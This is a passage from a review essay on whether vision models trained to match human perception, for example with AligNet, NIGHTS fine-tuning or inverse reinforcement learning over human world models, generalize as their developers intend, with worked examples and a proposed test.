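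Neural guidance must have given networks something besides a frequency preference. Shao and colleagues suspect that it changed how the networks arrange pictures internally. A network's representations of one object from different angles and in different lighting form a cluster, and these clusters are more compact and easier to separate in guided networks. A small perturbation would then be less likely to push a picture into the wrong cluster. On this account, networks come to favour certain frequencies because those frequencies stay stable when an object's appearance changes. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training networks to copy only the coarse arrangement of human brain responses produced a similar benefit.

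## Testing whether human-aligned models generalize as intended

Blurring OpenCLIP's input made its errors more like people's, and an infant-like training sequence made a network rely more on shape. Neither result shows that the model would handle new cases as its developers wanted. "Generalization" can mean higher accuracy on new data, making the same errors as people, or following the rule people meant. A model can achieve any one of these without the other two.

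Suppose a developer wants a program that finds every photograph containing a cat. The test set has 100 new photographs, half of them with a cat. The developer's current program classifies 88 correctly. People who only glance at each photograph get 85 right, because they miss 15 cats in deep shadow. Three new programs give these results:

| Program | How it answers | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
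| A | "Cat" whenever there is a sofa | 96 | Four cats in gardens, which people recognize |
| B | Copies people's answers after a glance | 85 | The same 15 cats that people miss |
| C | Looks for cats, but in grainy copies of the photographs | 80 | 20 cats, at random |

Only A is more accurate than the current program, because nearly all the cats in the training and test photographs happen to be on sofas. Only B makes the same errors as people, but the developer also wanted it to find the cats in the shadows, which people miss. Only C applies the intended rule, but it does so badly and has the lowest accuracy. A photograph of an empty sofa would show that A relies on sofas, but an ordinary test set may not contain one.

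### How wrong concepts lead to wrong goals

A model uses evidence such as labels, instructions or actions to learn what people want, and the meaning of that evidence depends on the concepts behind it. Rane and colleagues study this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers from a person's actions which outcomes that person values. Standard methods assume that the person fully understands their surroundings.

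In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If Alice doesn't realize the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The experiments turn the city into a grid. Each building is a block of three by three squares, and some blocks contain a lighter square, called a notch, that people can walk through. Suppose we watch Alice on three maps. She chooses the bakery on the one map where she can reach it without a notch, and fast food on the other two. Suppose also that people choose their favourite 90 percent of the time when they think they can reach both places, and that they always go to the only place they think they can reach. With these invented numbers, each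 combination of preference and knowledge gives Alice's three choices a different probability:

| Alice prefers | Knows about notches | Probability of her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that everyone knows about notches considers only the top two rows. If both preferences seemed equally likely beforehand, this observer now gives fast food a probability of 0.081/0.090, or 90 percent. An observer who saw the same choices but started with all four rows equally likely gives the bakery a probability of 0.909/1.09, or 83 percent. This second observer would also favour fast food if they had initially believed that fewer than about 8 percent of people overlook notches.

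In general, the second observer computes

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

where *R* is what the person values, *T̃* is how the person thinks the world works, and *ζ* is the observed behaviour. Rane and colleagues' version uses every step of the route as well as the destination. In their simulations, an observer that inferred only values did well when the simulated person understood notches. When the person didn't understand them and preferred the less accessible goal, this observer was confidently wrong, while the one that inferred both was right.

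They also derive an upper limit on how much reward the mistake can cost:

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}\,D}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the largest single reward. *D* measures how far the person's view of the world is from the truth. Each possible move has a total, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and assumed probabilities of ending up in each place, and *D* is the largest of these totals. When someone mistakes a notch for a wall, *D* is 2, its highest possible value. With γ = 0.9, the formula's limit on the loss is then 180 times *R*<sub>max</sub>, although no two strategies can differ in value by more than 20 times *R*<sub>max</sub>. The formula therefore allows a large loss in this case but doesn't show that one will occur, and the simulations are better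 evidence of that.

Rane and colleagues then showed 100 people the routes of four simulated walkers and asked whether each walker knew about notches and whether it preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 percent of participants inferred the preference correctly. In the hard one, where the walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, 70 percent inferred it correctly. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the model that inferred both values and knowledge and at 0.76 with the one that inferred only values, but each correlation was computed from only four points.

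The instructions told participants that notches are easy to overlook and that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think it is accessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can take another person's understanding into account when told it may be limited, but not that they do so unprompted. Overlooking a notch is also arguably closer to missing a fact than to having a different concept.

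The same reasoning applies to a vision model that groups objects differently from people. Suppose a household robot classifies cushions with a tabby print as cats. It sees its owner put the cat out every night and leave the cushions on the sofa. It infers that the owner wants some cats outside and others indoors. More observations of the same kind would only strengthen this conclusion.

### Do human-like models need fewer examples?

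If a model represents things as people do, a few human-chosen examples might be enough to teach it a new category. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, make this idea precise by imagining a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a lizard or to a fern?" The student interprets each answer using its own representation. If the two disagree on a share ε of such questions, the student receives each answer through a noisy channel that reverses it with probability ε. The useful information per answer, in bits, is

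$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers needed grows as 1/*C*. With 90 percent agreement, *C* is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one that agrees perfectly. With 75 percent agreement it needs 5.3 times as many, and with 50 percent no number is enough. With 10 percent agreement, the factor is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that nine answers in ten are reversed can reverse them back. Plotted against agreement, learning should therefore follow a U shape.

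Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They then trained simple classifiers on each network's representation, using 1 to 80 examples of each category in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The most human-like networks learned best, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The networks' accuracies on altered or difficult pictures had the same pattern:

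| Test pictures | Five most human-like (%) | Five nearest the average (%) | Five least human-like (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most networks (ImageNet-A) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and statues (ImageNet-R) | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These groups contain only 15 of the 491 networks. Across all 491, how far a network's alignment was from the average explained about 3 to 6 percent of the variance in these accuracies and about 20 percent of the variance in learning from one example per category. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

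The U-shaped curve in the data may not be the one in the theory. In the theory, learning is worst at 50 percent agreement, the level an unrelated representation would produce, and it improves below that only if the student's answers are systematically reversed. Trained networks rarely differ from people in that way. Even the worst network that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested on human odd-one-out judgments scored slightly above chance. If the least human-like networks in the larger comparison were also near chance, they should learn worst according to the theory. Their success may have another cause, such as their design. For example, all the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

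### Training on human similarity judgments

A correlation across existing networks can't show that making a network more human-like would improve it, so researchers have begun to retrain networks on human similarity judgments. However, a network can lose useful distinctions as it learns to match those judgments. In 2023, some of the researchers behind the Levels dataset introduced gLocal, which stretches and rotates a trained network's representation to fit human judgments while keeping each picture's nearest neighbours in place. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that a version without this protection matched human judgments slightly better but did worse on other tasks.

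Their later method, AligNet, published in *Nature* in 2025, also changes the network itself. It has three steps:

1. They fitted a linear transformation of the representation of SigLIP-So400m, a large image-and-text model, to the human judgments in THINGS. This model became the teacher. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, with an upper limit of 66.7.
2. They used the teacher to group ImageNet pictures into clusters and drew ten million triples, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triple, the teacher gave a probability that each pair was the most similar.
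3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The training error for one triple compares the teacher's probabilities *p* with the student's *q*:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose a triple contains a lizard, a snake and a fern. The teacher gives the lizard and snake a probability of 0.80, the lizard and fern 0.15, and the snake and fern 0.05. A student that relies too much on colour gives the same pairs 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The error is about 0.53, and would be 0 if the student matched all three numbers. Training on the probabilities also teaches the student how uncertain people are, which a single correct answer would not.

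The students came to agree with people much more closely. On triples from broadly different categories, the ViT-B classifier's accuracy rose from 36 to 68 percent. In its representations, the lizards that had been near plants moved towards other animals.

Performance on other tasks mostly improved too. When a classifier had only one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. All the networks in the main comparison also did better on ImageNet-A, by as much as 9.5 percentage points. Gains were consistent on BREEDS, a benchmark in which a model might train on Dalmatians and be tested on poodles under the shared label "dog". Results were mixed for pictures with noise, blur or other damage and for artistic renditions, where the average improved but the SigLIP students got slightly worse. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on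 altered pictures was negligible or harmful.

### How much the human judgments contribute

Students in this procedure learn from a large, capable teacher as well as from people. To separate the two influences, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with a teacher that had never been fitted to human judgments. The table shows the students' odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS:

| Student | Original (%) | Ordinary teacher (%) | Human-aligned teacher (%) |
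|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

The human judgments made the students much more human-like, but they helped much less with learning from one example, where most of the improvement also appeared with the ordinary teacher. The aligned teacher still had a small, statistically significant advantage, giving the better result in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. Random triples produced consistently worse one-shot results than triples drawn from clusters.

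BREEDS gives somewhat better evidence that the human judgments help. Even the teacher improved after training on its own human-aligned answers, which knowledge from a stronger model can't explain. On one part of the benchmark, some students outperformed the teacher. Exposure to ImageNet pictures and the selection of triples could still account for part of these gains.

A network that started from random weights and learned only from the AligNet triples agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the other students did. But with one example for each ImageNet category, its accuracy was about 27 percent, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP student of the same size. Human-like similarity was evidently not enough for it to tell many specific categories apart.

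Training directly on the THINGS judgments usually reduced one-example accuracy. The judgments cover only 1,854 pictures, so the networks probably overfitted to those pictures. Anyone making a model more human-like should therefore test it on unrelated tasks before and after training.

### Which judgments to use, and when

The judgments in NIGHTS concern finer visual similarity than those in THINGS. Sundaram and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, fine-tuned several networks on NIGHTS and found that they largely kept their performance on tasks outside the training material, including medical images. The tuned networks did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth and 16 of 20 on dividing a scene into its parts. They lost accuracy on some natural-photograph tasks they had been good at before tuning.

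Many NIGHTS triples show different numbers of objects, so people's choices probably made the networks more sensitive to number, which may explain the gains in counting. If so, the gains came from information about number in these judgments, and training on other human judgments might not produce them. In comparisons between datasets, training on NIGHTS also helped more than training on judgments about small image distortions or broad categories.

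The timing of the training can matter even more. In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the image encoder of a small CLIP model on NIGHTS before training the model on 15 million captioned pictures. The resulting model was more accurate than one that started from random settings on 23 of 29 classification datasets, tied on one and did worse on five. ImageNet accuracy rose from 15.1 to 18.9 percent, while accuracy on Caltech-101, another set of object photographs, fell from 47.9 to 44.7 percent. The study had no control model trained first on the same pictures with shuffled human answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on pictures.

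When Hu and colleagues trained on the same judgments after the captions instead, the model agreed with 91 percent of the human choices in NIGHTS but lost most of its other abilities. The first caption it chose for a picture was correct in 14.2 percent of cases before this training and 1.3 percent after. The model's greater human-likeness clearly did not generalize. CLIP depends on matching pictures to captions, and the late training changed the image encoder but not the text encoder, so the drop may reflect a mismatch between the two encoders rather than worse visual features. Training a new classifier on the image encoder alone would help distinguish these explanations.

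In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that the type of judgment also affects how well image encoders match brain activity. They used recordings from the scalp to work out which of 200 pictures a person had seen for a tenth of a second. Tuning DINOv2 on NIGHTS raised accuracy from 20.6 to 41.9 percent, but only by about one percentage point for people whose recordings were not in the training data. Encoders aligned with gLocal, which uses THINGS, did about as well as unaligned ones. We can therefore predict little from the label "human-aligned" without knowing which human judgments a model matches.

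### Do perceptual biases predict accuracy?

Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether human-like perceptual biases are associated with better generalization in their 48 ResNet-50s. They compared shape bias, reliance on low or high frequencies, and the recognition channel with accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary pictures, damaged or difficult ones, sketches and other renditions, and pictures with adversarial perturbations. No single bias predicted accuracy on all four groups.

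Networks with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on renditions and under attack was highest when shape bias was near 0.5, and lower on either side. Among the other networks, shape bias had a moderate relation to accuracy on renditions and no relation to the other results. The tests may partly explain that relation, because the renditions included pictures whose original texture had been replaced, and recognizing these depends largely on shape. Reliance on low frequencies predicted better accuracy under attack but had no meaningful relation to most other results across all the networks.

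Gavrikov and Keuper also cite Mummadi and colleagues (2021), who altered training pictures in a way that increased shape bias without making networks more robust to everyday image damage, so a stronger shape bias is not enough to produce that robustness. The improved robustness that Geirhos and colleagues found after training on repainted pictures may have come from the variety of those pictures, with the higher shape bias as a side effect.

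*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that using larger models, training them longer and altering the training images more strongly usually raises accuracy but reduces agreement with people about image distortions.

These results are evidence against using a perceptual bias to raise accuracy. They are weaker evidence about whether a network generalizes as intended, because a network can lose accuracy when it stops using a cue its developers never wanted it to use. If program A stopped relying on sofas, it would get fewer of the 100 photographs right until it had learned to recognize cats. The negative relation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy could partly have the same cause. Testing this requires pictures on which the intended rule and the alternatives give different answers.

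### A direct test of the intended rule

Among the benchmarks used with AligNet, BREEDS comes closest to testing whether a model generalizes as intended, because a model should still classify a new breed of dog as a dog. But a network could do this by using grass, leads or fur, which appear with many breeds, so higher accuracy on BREEDS doesn't show which rule the network learned.

A direct test would start by writing down the intended rule and its most plausible rivals. For cats, the intended rule might be the presence of the animal, with tabby texture and sofas as rivals. The experimenter would train a simple classifier on the network's representation, using only pictures on which all three rules agree: tabby cats on sofas, and scenes with none of the three cues. The test pictures would separate the rules:

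| Test picture | Intended rule | Texture rule | Sofa rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairless cat in a garden | Cat | No cat | No cat |
| Tabby-print cushion on a lawn | No cat | Cat | No cat |
| Empty plain sofa | No cat | No cat | Cat |
| Tabby cat on a lawn | Cat | Cat | No cat |

Each rule produces its own pattern of answers, but average accuracy can hide the differences. With equal numbers of each kind of picture, the texture rule scores 50 percent, and so does a network that always answers "no cat". *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that averaging over many pictures when comparing models and brains can likewise hide the fact that two systems respond well to different pictures. It also warns that a flexible mapping between two systems can make them look more alike than they are. This is a reason to keep the added classifier simple and train it only on the ambiguous pictures.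 If it were also trained on hairless cats, it could learn the intended rule from their labels, and the test would no longer show which rule the network's representation favours.

People should do the same task with the same examples. If they don't agree that the hairless animal is a cat, the experimenter can't use the picture to test whether a network follows their rule. The most informative comparison would be between a student of the human-aligned teacher and a student of the ordinary one, since both learned from the same pictures and the same large model. The experimenter should also check that the two students are equally accurate on ordinary cats and sofas. Otherwise, one might appear to follow the rule better only because it recognizes the objects better.

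Checking which part of a picture drives the network's answer is not a substitute, because a network can use the region containing the cat and still rely entirely on the cat's fur. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that the overlap between the regions that mattered to a model and those that people attended to did not predict how well people could locate the model's features (a correlation of 0.14 across six models).

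Experimenters can run a stricter version of this test on a vision-language model, because they can state the rule in words and then change it. Using the same four pictures, they could ask whether there is a cat, whether anything has a tabby pattern, and whether there is a sofa. No fixed preference for shape or texture would produce the right answers to all three questions. Gavrikov and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind when they asked vision-language models about shape and texture, and the models often failed to follow the stated rule. The test needs only a model's answers, so experimenters could run it on commercial models from 2026. AligNet and the NIGHTS experiments retrained image encoders and a small CLIP model, so their gains may not carry over to these commercial models.

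The hardest cases would be those where people can't apply their own rule perfectly. Suppose someone with red-green colour blindness sorts wires by colour, puts a few in the wrong box, and asks a model to finish the job. A model trained to match the person's answers would learn to repeat the mistakes. A model that treated every choice as deliberate might infer that the person wanted some green wires among the red ones. To finish the job as intended, the model would have to recognize the colours correctly and infer that the person can't always tell red from green.
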